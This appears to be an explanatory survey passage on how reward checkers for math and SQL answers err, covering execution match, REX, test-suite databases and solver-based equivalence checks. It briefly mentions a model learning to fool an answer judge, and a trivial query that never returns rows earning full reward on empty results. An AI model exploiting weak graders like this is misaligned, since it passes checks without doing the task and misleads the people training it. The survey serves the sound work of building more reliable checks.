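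A string match would reject the unexpanded square, but it would also reject 1 + 2x + x², which is a correct expansion. A better check would test separately that the expressions are equal and that no bracketed product or power remains. Xin's audit can't detect this kind of error because it uses the reference answers without their questions. An unreduced fraction has the same value as the reduced one, but whether it is a correct answer depends on the question.

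The precision figures above come from problems with fairly short answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, examined longer answers, such as matrices, piecewise functions and equations from graduate-level mathematics and physics. They compared Math-Verify with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by sampling 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each of the 200 answers, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed.

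Math-Verify was right in 10 of the 168 cases. The precision and recall in the paper imply that it accepted 88 wrong answers and rejected 70 correct ones. One rejected answer differed from the reference only in the order of its symbols and the typeface of the imaginary unit i. The sample leaves out every case in which Math-Verify agreed with o3, so these results don't give its overall accuracy on such answers. The researchers also chose equal numbers from both sides, so the near balance between the two errors doesn't show how common each is. The sample does show that near-perfect precision on short answers need not carry over to complicated ones.

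### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If the designer wants valid reasoning, correct answers reached through faulty steps are also false positives, and no answer comparison, however accurate, can detect them.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's right answers rested on incorrect or incomplete reasoning, based on researchers' reading of its solutions to 100 MATH problems. The share was 30% at the hardest level and about 30% for problems where only one of 256 attempts gave the right answer. The latter figure suggests that rare successes are more likely than common ones to be luck.

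Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from a small model into six types, with human reviewers checking the result:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | divides by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
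| Generalising from a few cases | tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | confused work, then suddenly the correct value | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the best case happens to be | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these types are more serious than others. Many teachers would forgive an unchecked division by x, but cancelling the 6s is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar faults, including a solution that ends with the right answer despite giving ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847.

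Mang and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains many of the miracle steps. They made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of faulty solution. This fits with memorisation but doesn't prove it, because a model might also narrow down the plausible values from the question.

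They then tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems where their small model had used faulty reasoning every time it got the right answer. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Problems picked this way are unusually likely to produce right answers with flawed reasoning, so these rates are a poor estimate for ordinary problems. Newer models may also do better.

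There is an argument that rewarding answers alone still favours sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, let p be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

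sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  flawed: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training on average makes sound reasoning more likely. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the averages are about +0.61 and −0.61.

However, a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets +0.82 in this example, the same reward as a sound one. The argument also depends on the gap between α and β. If the model remembers the answer, flawed reasoning may succeed almost as often as sound reasoning, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce flawed reasoning in such cases. In their run, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still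 contained flaws. A small language model graded the reasoning, checking each solution several times to reduce errors.

### Which error dominates for which comparison

Text comparison produces far more false negatives than false positives. Two answers that are identical after clean-up nearly always mean the same thing, but one value can be written in many ways. VERL's checker rejected 8% to 22% of correct math responses and accepted almost no wrong ones. Researchers still use such strict rules. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) treats `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.5 as different answers to MATH problems and warns that this may mislabel some answers.

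A check that uses a numeric tolerance rejects correct answers that the program can't convert to a number. It also risks accepting wrong answers once the tolerance is as large as a plausible mistake, which for integers means one.

When answers are short, symbolic comparison also errs mainly by rejecting correct ones, though it errs less often than text comparison. On long, structured answers it both rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, and the evidence doesn't show which error is more common. When the task is to change an expression's form, false positives are the main danger. They also become a much larger problem for every comparison if the designer requires sound reasoning. The 8% of right answers with faulty reasoning in the 2022 count is close to the share of correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, and the 30% on the hardest problems is well above that share.

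Language-model judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In the MATH-500 measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Both error rates were higher than the rule-based checker's.

Many designers therefore use a model only to recheck answers that the rules reject, as in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026). On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues found that adding a specially trained judge for this purpose raised Math-Verify's recall from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered its precision from 98.8% to 98.0%. Recovering correct answers that the rules rejected can improve training, although Huang and colleagues also saw a model learn to fool one such judge. This setup cannot remove the rules' false positives, because the judge checks only rejected answers.

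## How are two SQL queries compared by running them?

Two SQL queries can differ in wording and still always return the same rows. Both of these list the students who entered between 2020 and 2022:

`SELECT name FROM students WHERE entry_year BETWEEN 2020 AND 2022`

`SELECT name FROM students WHERE entry_year >= 2020 AND entry_year <= 2022`

BETWEEN includes both end points, so both queries return the same results on any database that has this table. A checker that compared text would still reject one query if the other were the gold query.

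A program could first rewrite both queries in a standard form, as math checkers do with answers. *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) gives 26 rules for doing this, including one for BETWEEN, but many of these rules hold only for some data. For example, the paper includes two queries that find the weight of the heaviest dog. The first, `SELECT MAX(weight) FROM dogs`, takes the maximum. The second, `SELECT weight FROM dogs ORDER BY weight DESC LIMIT 1`, sorts the weights in descending order and keeps the first. They agree only if the table has at least one row, because on an empty table the first query returns one row with a missing value and the second returns no rows.

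Execution match runs both queries on one database and checks whether they return the same result. This is easier than determining whether they would return the same result on every database. No program can do that for all pairs of queries, so no list of rules can cover every case.

### From matching queries to matching results

On WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 questions about single tables, the model in *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) matched the gold query for 48.3% of the questions and returned the gold result for 59.4%. The 11-point difference includes both correct queries written differently and wrong queries that happened to return the right result. *Seq2SQL* also used execution results as a reward for reinforcement learning, years before the term RLVR existed. *SQLNet* (2017) added a measure between query matching and result matching, which converts both queries to a standard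 form and then compares them.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a harder collection with 10,181 questions on 200 databases, made structural comparison the usual measure for a while. It proposed component matching, exact matching and execution accuracy. Component matching splits each query into clauses, such as the selected columns, the filter and the sorting, and scores each clause separately, while exact matching requires every clause to be right (*SyntaxSQLNet*, 2018). Spider's annotators all used the same pattern when several equivalent queries were possible, to keep the gold queries uniform.

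The original measures did not score the values in a query, so the query from *Reward Blindness* that filters for 'Female' where the database stores 'F' would have passed exact matching, although its count is wrong. Ascoli and colleagues found that Spider's matching program also ignored which columns a join connects and treated a query for the first row as equal to a query for the first two.

Exact matching also favoured models that had learned Spider's style. On Spider's development questions, a system that prompted ChatGPT without Spider examples scored 79.8% by execution but only 46.9% by exact matching. A model fine-tuned on Spider scored 83.5% by execution and 79.4% by exact matching.

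*Relation Aware Semi-autoregressive Semantic Parsing for NL2SQL* (2021) reports that the Spider leaderboard had both structural matching and execution scores by that year. BIRD then dropped structural matching. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) defined BIRD's two measures as execution accuracy and an efficiency score that counts speed only when the result is right. Execution was also used to build the dataset. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts stepped in when the results differed.

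Some training still uses text matching. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) gives one reward when the generated query exactly matches the gold query and another when their results match.

### One check, step by step

A checker that uses execution match does the following:

1. Extract the query from the model's output.
2. Run it on the database, with a time limit. If it fails or runs out of time, return 0.
3. Run the gold query on the same database, or load its stored result.
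4. Compare the two sets of rows by a fixed rule, and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The time limit matters because a query with a missing join condition pairs every row of one table with every row of another. BIRD's databases average 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider, so such a query can run for a long time. The limit can also reject a correct but slow query, which is a false negative if the user only wanted the right answer.

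For the comparison in step 4, Li and colleagues' formula requires the two "result sets" to be equal, without defining how to compare rows. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, state the rule precisely. If P is the model's query, G the gold query and D the database, then

match(P, G, D) = 1 if, for every row r, r ∈ P(D) ⇔ r ∈ G(D), and 0 otherwise.

Every row in one result must appear somewhere in the other. The number of times a row appears and its position don't matter, but the values within a row must be in the same order.

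Published descriptions of BIRD disagree on whether column order matters. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) write in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that BIRD compares all the values as one set and so ignores column order. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *DualSQL* that the standard check rejects reordered columns, which agrees with the formula above. The rest of this section uses that formula.

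### What sets, multisets and lists ignore

Suppose the question is "List the name and entry year of every chess club member, earliest entry first." Two members called Ana entered in 2021, so the gold query returns three rows:

(Ana, 2021), (Ana, 2021), (Ben, 2023)

A checker could compare results as sets, as multisets (which also count how often each row occurs) or as lists (which also keep the order). The table shows what each comparison does with five other results.

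| Model's result | Acceptable? | Sets | Multisets | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, 2021), (Ben, 2023) | no, one member is missing | false positive | reject | reject |
| (Ana, 2021), (Ben, 2023), (Ben, 2023) | no, the wrong row is repeated | false positive | reject | reject |
| (Ben, 2023), (Ana, 2021), (Ana, 2021) | no, the order is wrong | false positive | false positive | reject |
| (2021, Ana), (2021, Ana), (2023, Ben) | yes, only the columns are swapped | false negative | false negative | false negative |
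| (Ana, 2021, F), (Ana, 2021, F), (Ben, 2023, M) | yes, with a harmless extra column | false negative | false negative | false negative |

Comparing results as lists looks best here only because the question asks for an order. If the question didn't include "earliest entry first", the third result would be correct, but a list comparison would reject it. SQL doesn't guarantee row order unless the query contains ORDER BY, so a correct query could pass or fail depending on how the database read the table.

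The right treatment of duplicates also depends on the question. The answer to "Which years did members enter in?" should probably list each year once, but if the gold query repeats years, a multiset comparison would reject a correct query that doesn't. A set comparison ignores duplicates only in the final result. If one query counts three members and another counts two distinct names, the results are 3 and 2, and all three comparisons treat them as different.

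Renggli and colleagues counted the Spider test questions where ignoring row order or duplicate rows could affect the verdict. In 24 questions, about 1%, the gold query sorts its rows without limiting how many it returns, so ignoring row order could let a wrong answer through. In another 151, about 7%, the gold query is a simple selection with DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates, though very few of those questions ask for distinct values. The researchers warn that accepting a query without DISTINCT could be a false positive. That is true if answers are judged against the gold query, but rejecting such a query would often be an error if they are judged against the question.

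### Correct results in a different layout

Swapped columns cause false negatives under all three comparisons. A model can't always avoid these by following the column order in the question, because Renggli and colleagues found many Spider questions that name the columns in a different order from the gold query. The gold queries are also inconsistent about whether a group's name or its total comes first. Spider's own execution check reduces this problem by mapping result columns to database columns, so the order of the result columns doesn't matter.

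However, ignoring column order can produce false positives. If a question asks for each employee and their manager, the row (Ana, Ben) means that Ben manages Ana, while (Ben, Ana) means that Ana manages Ben. A checker that tries both column orders would accept a result with the two roles reversed.

It is also often unclear which columns a query should return. One Spider question asks for the name and location of the oldest painting, but the gold query also returns the year, so a model that returns exactly what the question asked for gets 0. For "Which state has most number of students?", the gold query returns only the state, so a model that adds the number of students also gets 0. These are false negatives for a reader who wanted the information. When a question asks for full names, one query may return first and last names in two columns and another may join them into one, and reordering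 columns can't make those results match.

Differences in column names are less of a problem, because the formula for BIRD compares only rows, so a column called "total" can match one called "count". *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does, however, list these differences among the common causes of false negatives.

Models can learn some layout rules. Chen and colleagues instruct their model to return only the requested information, and in one example it reasons that a question about which of two players is older needs just a name. Training should be able to reinforce this convention if the gold queries follow it, but the model can only guess when they don't, as with the extra year for the painting.

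Rounding causes false negatives when the checker requires exact equality. If the gold query returns 3.3333 and the model's query rounds it to 3.33, the rows differ. A tolerance would accept the rounded value, but it can also accept wrong answers that are close to the right one, as in numeric math checks. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (Martín-Abellán and Kröll, 2026) allows a difference of 0.01 when comparing query results. That is negligible for a voltage of 230 but not for a ratio between 0 and 1, where the checker would accept 0.915 in place of 0.921.

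Missing values, which SQL calls NULL, can make two reasonable queries disagree. Renggli and colleagues give the example of a request for sculptures "not located in gallery 226". The gold query selects sculptures whose location is different from gallery 226. In SQL, comparing a missing value with anything gives neither true nor false, so this query leaves out the one sculpture with no recorded location and returns nothing. A query that includes sculptures with unknown locations returns that sculpture and scores 0. If the user would have wanted to see the sculpture, that score is a false negative.

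Ties can lead the checker to reject a correct query when the gold query uses LIMIT, which keeps only the first few rows. Suppose the question is "What is the first name of the oldest person?" and two people share the highest age. A gold query that sorts by age and keeps one row returns one of them, but the query doesn't determine which. A correct model query written differently might return the other person, or both, and the checker would reject either result. These are false negatives whether the checker compares results as sets, multisets or lists. About 15% of Spider's test questions have gold queries that sort and then apply a limit, although a tie matters only if it falls at the cut-off. If the test database has no such tie, the queries agree there but could still differ on other data.

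### Robust execution match

DualSQL, a system that Chen and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a comparison called robust execution match (REX) to address both kinds of error. It treats the two results as tables and searches for the best way to line them up:

1. Check whether the gold query contains ORDER BY. If it does, rows must match in order. If not, the program may reorder them.
2. Pair columns that have the same name in both results.
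3. Pair the remaining columns by content, using an assignment algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. If no names match and row order is free, try the possible column orders and find the best pairing of rows for each.
5. Compute a similarity score, and reduce it in proportion if the model's result has extra rows or columns. Count the queries as equivalent only if the score is exactly 1.

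In the chess club example, REX rejects the first three results and accepts the one with swapped columns. It still rejects the one with an extra column, because a result with three columns can score at most 2/3 when the gold result has two.

REX therefore removes most of the errors in that table, but it is somewhat less flexible and slower. Because it counts duplicates, it can reject a correct query that differs from the gold query only in using DISTINCT. It can also reject correct results when the gold query sorts by a column with ties. If Ana and Cem both entered in 2021, sorting by year allows either to come first, but REX requires the order that the gold query returned. It can also reject correct results when an annotator added an unnecessary ORDER BY to the gold query.

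The search is also much slower than comparing sets. Four columns have 24 possible orders, and the time to pair rows grows with the cube of the number of rows. When results have more than four columns and no required row order, REX saves time by aligning rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values, which may misalign some rows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REX can still give false signals.

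REX is described as stricter than ordinary execution match, but it sometimes gives higher scores. On Spider, two untrained models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both scored 78.9% by execution match. Under REX, the smaller model scored 81.4% and the larger one 76.1%, a gap of 5.3 points. This is probably because REX accepts reordered columns but rejects results with the wrong duplicates or row order, and the two models differed in how often they produced each.

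To test REX as a reward, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each comparison and measured both versions on BIRD's development questions.

| Reward used in training | Score by execution match | Score by REX |
|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| REX | 69.6 | 66.7 |

Training with REX raised the REX score by 3.0 points, as expected, since the reward measured that score. The 0.4-point gain in ordinary execution match is small enough to be noise. The error analysis gives better evidence that the comparison rule affects what a model learns. The model trained with execution match had trouble with questions that needed DISTINCT or ORDER BY, where execution match often gave right and wrong queries the same reward.

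### Graded variants

Martín-Abellán and Kröll report three scores for each system. The strict score requires the model's result to have the same columns as the gold result, in the same order. The partial score allows any column order. The relaxed score also allows extra columns, as long as some selection of the model's columns matches the gold result and the number of rows is the same.

They used these scores to evaluate systems that answer questions about electricity meters. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of two of these systems on 49 questions over five runs. One runs several cooperating agents on a small local model, and the other uses a single agent with a large model.

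| System | Strict | Any column order | Extra columns allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents, 9 billion parameters | 32.2 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Single agent, 397 billion parameters | 36.7 | 37.1 | 54.7 |

Allowing any column order made little difference, while allowing extra columns added 8.5 points for the small model and 17.6 for the large one. The researchers attribute the large model's gain to its tendency to add useful columns. A strict reward would therefore have penalised the large model more for the layout of its results.

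The relaxed version doesn't check whether the model identified the right columns. A query that returns every column of a table can pass because the requested ones are among them. Extra columns also make an accidental match more likely. If the gold result has two columns and the model's result has ten, there are 90 ordered pairs of columns that could match. If the answer is a single number, a query passes when it returns one row with that number in any column.

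Even the relaxed version appears to reject some acceptable queries. Two domain experts reviewed the rejected queries from each of four system configurations, and both accepted between 25% and 37.5% of them. These rates are rough because each configuration had only 16 to 24 rejected queries. The experts also judged whether an alternative reading of the question was acceptable, which rearranging the result cannot determine.

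*SQL-ASTRA* (2026) loosens the comparison further by matching the values in each column separately, without checking which values belong in the same row. It gives such matches only limited partial credit. Renggli and colleagues instead suggest storing every acceptable gold query and accepting a result that matches the result of any of them. This would handle the painting's optional year without allowing extra columns for every question, but someone would have to write the alternatives, and ambiguous questions can have a great many.

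### The rewards in two training systems

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 among the systems that established execution-based rewards in 2025. Nair and colleagues describe the rewards of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 as plain execution match, and the original papers give more detail.

*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if a query's result matches the reference query's, 0.1 if the query runs but returns a different result, and 0 otherwise. It compares results by the strictest criteria available, such as BIRD's guidelines.

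*SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds together four rewards. The output gets +1 or −1 for its format, +2 or −2 for whether the query runs, and +3 or −3 for whether the result is correct. If a step fails, the later steps give 0. Correct queries also get a length bonus, which is larger when the response is longer and when the query makes up more of the final answer. The table shows the sums of these rewards for outputs in the required format.

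| Output | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | SQL-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 1 | 6, plus up to 1.5 for length |
| Runs, but wrong result | 0.1 | 0 |
| Does not run | 0 | −1 |

Under GRPO, only the relative distances between rewards matter, so the two sets of rewards are nearly equivalent despite their different numbers. Without the length bonus, adding 1 to each SQL-R1 reward and dividing by 7 gives 1, 0.14 and 0, close to the other system's 1, 0.1 and 0. The reward in both systems therefore depends mainly on the result comparison.

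SQL-R1's length bonus matters when all the outputs in a group are correct. Arctic's reward gives these outputs an advantage of 0, while under SQL-R1's reward their advantages come only from any differences in the bonus, and dividing by the spread enlarges those differences.

Yao and colleagues also filtered the training data before applying their reward. They removed questions whose gold query returned no rows, because any query that ran and returned no rows would match, which could give misleading rewards. They also removed questions whose queries took more than five seconds. Together, the two filters removed about 1,400 questions from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

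## How often does comparing SQL results get it wrong, and what catches the errors?

Two SQL queries can ask for different things and still return the same result on a particular database. Suppose the question is "How many customers have placed an order?" and the orders table has two rows:

| Order | Customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |

The gold query, `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders`, counts distinct customers and returns 2. A model writes `SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders`, which counts orders. It also returns 2, so the model gets the full reward. If Ana, one of the two customers, places another order, the gold query still returns 2 but the model's query returns 3. Comparing the results as sets, multisets or lists makes no difference here, because each result is a single cell.

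A query with a missing filter can also pass by coincidence. One BIRD question asks for the college of a person called Katy who has a particular major. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a system whose query filtered by first name but not by major. It passed, presumably because the database has only one Katy. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a query that should list sales staff earning more than $50,000 but omits the salary condition. It passes if everyone in sales earns more than that.

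A wrong query is especially likely to match the gold query's result by coincidence when that result is empty. If the gold query looks for students who entered before 2015 and the database has none, a query for students who entered before 2010 also returns nothing and counts as correct, as does one that misspells a filter value. Zeng and colleagues warn that sparse test data lets many wrong queries pass in this way. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, note that `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which never returns a row, earns the maximum reward whenever the correct result is empty, regardless of what the question is. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's developers removed these questions from their training data, while Zhu and Choi changed the filters so that every question had a non-empty answer.

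### Running both queries on many databases

A wrong query is less likely to match by luck on many databases than on one. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used this idea to build a small collection of test databases for each of Spider's 1,034 development questions. They did it in three steps:

1. Make "neighbours" of the gold query by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, 34 with 33, or one column with another. This gave an average of 94 neighbours per gold query.
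2. Generate 1,000 random databases for each set of table definitions. Some of the values come from the gold query or are close to values in it, so a query about people aged 34 or over gets test rows with ages such as 34 and 35.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that the databases kept so far do not. Two queries are separated when they return different results.

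This left an average of 42 databases per gold query. A model's query counts as correct only if its results match the gold query's on all of them.

On Spider's original databases, 5% of the neighbours returned the same results as their gold queries. After testing on 1,000 random databases as well, less than 1% still matched, and most of those were equivalent to their gold queries. One exception replaced "younger than the average dog" with "no older than the average dog". Those two queries return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens in random data.

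The researchers then tested queries from 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries passed on Spider's own database but failed on the test suite, and the worst system had 9.0%. The average rose from 3.6% on the easiest questions to 11.0% on the hardest. These percentages are of all queries, including those that had already failed on the original database.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 100 queries that the test suite accepted but Spider's structural matching rejected, and all 100 were equivalent to the gold query. This is good evidence about the suite's acceptances, but it doesn't test its rejections. When the suite rejects a query, it has found a database on which the results differ, but that database may be impossible in reality. In the paper's example, a basketball database records each score and whether team A won. A random generator may create a game that team A won with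 the lower score, and two queries that always agree on real games would then return different results.

Building the test suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the gold queries on them took 75.3 minutes on one processor, or about 4.4 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. A version that needs less computation uses one generated database, and it gave the same verdicts as the full suite for all 21 systems. Zhong and colleagues suggest it for uses such as training, where occasional errors are tolerable.

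The test suites thoroughly test the conditions in the gold query but not necessarily those in the model's query, so a query that differs from the gold query only in some extreme case could still pass. The researchers never saw this happen, but they advised checking again once people began to optimise against the measure. *ParSEval*, by Chen, Miao and colleagues, presents a newer tool that uses both the gold query and the model's query to generate databases, and shows the user a database on which their results differ.

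### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Random databases reveal a difference between two queries only if they contain the right values. Bounded equivalence checking searches for those values directly. The checker limits the number of rows in each table and uses variables to represent every possible database within that limit. It then gives a constraint solver the conditions the variables must meet for the queries' results to differ. The solver is a program that either finds values meeting all the conditions or proves that none exist.

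Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with a table R that has an id column and a date of birth. The two queries are:

`SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1`

`SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2`

With a limit of one row, the check works as follows:

1. Let x₁ be the id in the only row and x₂ the date of birth. Each choice of values is a different one-row database.
2. Describe the first query's result. If x₁ > 1, it is one row containing x₁. Otherwise it is empty.
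3. Describe the second query's result in the same way, with x₁ > 2 as the condition.
4. Add the condition that the two results differ.
5. Ask the solver for values that meet all these conditions. It returns x₁ = 2, for which the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing.

Only an id of 2 can make the two queries return different results. A random 64-bit integer would almost never be 2, so Zhong and colleagues had to add values from the gold query to their random data.

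If the solver proves that no such values exist, the checker raises the limit to two rows and tries again. For example, the queries that count customers and orders always return the same number on a table with one row. With two rows, the solver can put Ana in both rows, and the queries return 1 and 2. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit, they found many more differences with two rows than with one, but few more after three.

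*VeriEQL* (2024) introduced the checker they built on. Its solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a database on which the two queries return different results. The database can have at most N rows per table and must obey declared rules, such as a rule that no two students share an id. If the solver finds no counterexample, the queries agree on every database within those limits.

The limit is needed because no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they agree on all databases. Any statement about a database's contents that can be written in first-order logic, such as "every student takes a course that no other student takes", can be turned into a SQL query that returns a row if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything only if no database makes the statement true. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that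 no program can decide, for every such statement, whether some database makes it true, so no program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries. A search through larger and larger databases will eventually find a difference if one exists, but otherwise it may never end.

Tool designers therefore have to choose which kind of mistake to allow, as *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some tools report that two queries are equivalent only when they have a proof, so they miss some equivalent pairs. Others report that two queries differ only when they have a counterexample, so they can miss differences that appear only in databases with more rows than the tool's limit. The second kind suits a reward better if the aim is to catch wrong queries that passed, because each rejection comes with a database that anyone can inspect.

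### Unsupported queries, false alarms and running time

A solver can only compare queries that the checker can translate into conditions. Klopfenstein and colleagues collected the queries that ten systems had written for BIRD's development questions and kept those that matched the gold result. They paired each query with its gold query, and the original VeriEQL could translate both in about 84% to 87% of each system's pairs. Their extended version, SpotIt, could translate 94% to 97%. Among other changes, they represented dates as separate years, months and days, with the correct number of days in each month, including in leap years. They also added text functions and BIRD's set comparison, since equivalence checkers usually compare multisets or lists.

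SpotIt still can't handle recursive queries or window functions, which compute values such as each row's rank within a result. This matters more on harder questions, such as those in the later Spider 2.0 collection, where SpotIt could translate only 61% of the accepted queries from one system and 51% of those from GPT-5.

The solver also raises some false alarms, because its model of SQL isn't exact. In one case, the query sorted posts by view count and kept the first, but both view counts were missing. VeriEQL modeled the rows as staying in their original order, while SQLite, the database program that BIRD uses, swapped them, so the two queries returned the same result on that database. To catch such cases, SpotIt runs both queries on every counterexample in SQLite. Between 93% and 96% of each system's counterexamples passed this test.

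SpotIt took an average of 0.9 to 3.9 seconds, depending on the system, on the query pairs it could tell apart. This is slower than simply comparing results, but the checks are independent, so many can run at once. A check that finds no difference can take longer because it has to work through every limit, and SpotIt allowed up to 600 seconds of processor time.

Larger row limits soon require a lot of computation. Ding and colleagues give an example from Spider in which two queries have 29 elements in total. Older checkers turn them into a solver formula with 2,916 elements when the limit is one row and 18,001 when it is three. The formulas are this large partly because these checkers describe every intermediate table and must allow for rows in any order.

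Ding and colleagues' own checker, SQLUTION, instead calculates how many times a row t appears in each result. In their example, one query returns hotels with fewer than four stars, followed by hotels that cost less than 500, and keeps duplicates. The other returns only the hotels with fewer than four stars. The two counts are:

f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]

f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4]

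Here hotel(t) is the number of times the row appears in the table, and each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. The solver only has to find a row for which f₁ and f₂ differ. For example, a three-star hotel costing 400 appears twice in the first result and once in the second. SQLUTION handled all 997 query pairs that the researchers took from Spider, while the best earlier checker of this kind supported 716. When both found a counterexample, SQLUTION took less than half as long in 92.9% of cases.

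### Ten systems under the stricter check

Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt, with a limit of five rows per table, to recheck the queries that had matched the gold result. They also tested each system's queries on the counterexamples found for the other systems. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the ten systems on BIRD's development questions. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of accepted queries that the full check showed could return a different result from the gold query.

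| System | Result comparison | Solver | Solver and shared counterexamples | Accepted queries separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 18.9 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 16.2 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 20.7 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 14.8 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 19.6 |

According to the paper's introduction, the ten systems lost between 11.3 and 14.2 points, but its detailed results show losses of 9.8 to 13.5 points with the solver alone and 10.2 to 14.3 with the shared counterexamples. In the rankings, CSC-SQL fell from first to fourth and Alpha-SQL from third to sixth, while GenaSQL-2 rose to first.

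These figures probably understate how often accepted queries differ from the gold query. If SpotIt couldn't translate a query or ran out of time, the query still passed unless another system's counterexample distinguished it from the gold query. SpotIt also missed differences that appear only with more than five rows.

### The gold query may be the wrong one

The solver can show that two queries differ, but not which one answers the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the CSC-SQL queries that SpotIt had shown to differ from the gold query. The model's query was the main problem in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in the remaining cases, about 64%.

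One of these questions asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The hospital codes normal levels as '-' and '+-'. The annotator tried to exclude both by writing `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the gold query excludes only '-'. One system's query correctly excluded both. The two queries return the same birthday on BIRD's database, but SpotIt found a database where the only patient has the code '+-'. On that database, the gold query returns the patient's birthday and the system's query returns nothing. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to this gold query.

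Other gold queries have simpler mistakes. One includes 1 January 2012 when the question asks for transactions after that date. Another sorts in the wrong direction and finds the last customer of the day instead of the first.

When the gold query contains an annotator's mistake, result comparison can accept a correct query only if the mistake doesn't change the result on the test database. The reward is then right, but a stricter comparison with the same gold query would reject the correct query.

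Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. One BIRD question asks how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 met certain conditions. One query counts examinations and the other counts distinct patients, and both return 2 on BIRD's database. The queries in the customer example differed in the same way, but Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings here, since a hospital might want to know either its workload or its number of patients. Another question asks for the comment with the highest score but doesn't specify how to handle ties, so the solver can make two reasonable queries return different results by creating one.

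The full check found that 207 of CSC-SQL's 1,094 accepted queries (19%) differed from the gold query. If 26% of those were the model's mistakes, as in the sample, then about 54 of the accepted queries, or 5%, were wrong. Because the sample had only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The estimate also leaves out wrong queries that the solver missed and queries that share the annotator's mistake.

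When many systems disagree with a gold query, the gold query is usually at fault. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that matched the gold result, but the full check found that they differed from the gold query. The researchers found that the gold query was wrong in 31 of these cases and the question was ambiguous in 3. The systems were wrong in the other 2.

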